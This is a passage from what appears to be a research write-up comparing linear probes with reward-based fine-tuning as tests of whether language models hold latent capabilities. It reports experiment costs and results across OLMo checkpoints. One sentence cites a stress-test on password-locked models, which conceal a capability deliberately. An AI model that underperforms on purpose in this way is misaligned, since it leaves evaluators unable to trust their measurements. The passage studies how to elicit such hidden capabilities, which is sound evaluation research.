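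Fine-tuning different models on the same small dataset helps separate the model's contribution from the data's. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tunes three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 29 solutions written by another model, DeepSeek R1. The 32B model recovers substantial reasoning performance, while the 1.5B and 7B models gain little or get worse, so the 29 solutions were evidently not enough by themselves. But larger models may also learn more from each solution, so the result does not show that the 32B model could already reason this way.

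### Probes and training compared

| | Linear probe | Training on correct answers | Training on random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | One pass over labelled examples, plus controls | Several training runs | Many runs, because results vary widely |
| Label leakage | The probe can learn the task | The model can learn the task | None through rewards, some through choosing runs |
| Named target variable | Needed, along with a layer and position | Not needed if answers can be scored | Needed only to the extent that scoring requires it |
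| Meaning of a negative result | This family of readouts did not find it there | This procedure did not reach it within the budget | These random walks did not reach it |

Probes take much less compute. The 64 runs on shared responses took about 17 hours on an Nvidia H200 GPU, including preliminary tests, or about 16 minutes per run. At that rate, the 12 runs for one checkpoint in the main experiment would take about three hours, plus the time those runs needed to generate their own responses.

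Training is the better test when nobody can name the variable a probe should predict. Mao and colleagues also tested checkpoints on writing short Python programs, which they scored by running them. A probe can't write such programs and could at most judge them. One mid-training checkpoint solved none of the 200 test problems at first. After training, its best run with correct rewards solved 22.0% of them, and its best run with random rewards solved 14.5%.

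If training fails to bring out a capability, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks it, particularly when the rewards are random. On the questions about invented facts, the checkpoint at 462 billion tokens never scored above 26.0% with random rewards, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but it reached 97.5% with correct rewards. Training can also fail with correct rewards. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, reinforcement learning sometimes made no progress because the starting model explored too poorly to find good answers. According to *The Elicitation Game* (2025), some latent capabilities were discovered only long after a model's release.

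Extrapolating from short training runs does not reliably show how much longer training can recover. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) removes layers from small models, which damages their mathematical ability, and then retrains them, which partly restores it. On a scale where 1 is full recovery, curves fitted to short trial runs levelled off at 0.10 for a Qwen model and 0.04 for SmolLM2, but with longer training the models reached 0.29 and 0.34. For a Llama model, the curve predicted full recovery, but the model reached 0.58. It was not possible to tell from a short run whether a skill was returning slowly or not at all.

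The OLMo checkpoints would allow a direct comparison of the two criteria. A researcher could train the same probe at all 25 pretraining checkpoints, for example to distinguish right from wrong candidate answers to the word problems, and use a text classifier as a baseline. The researcher could then test whether the probe's accuracy predicts the mean gain from correct rewards better than the checkpoint's own accuracy does, after rescoring the answers to ignore any text that follows them. The most informative checkpoints would be those spanning the sharp rise between 462 and 839 billion tokens, ideally with more than four training runs at each.
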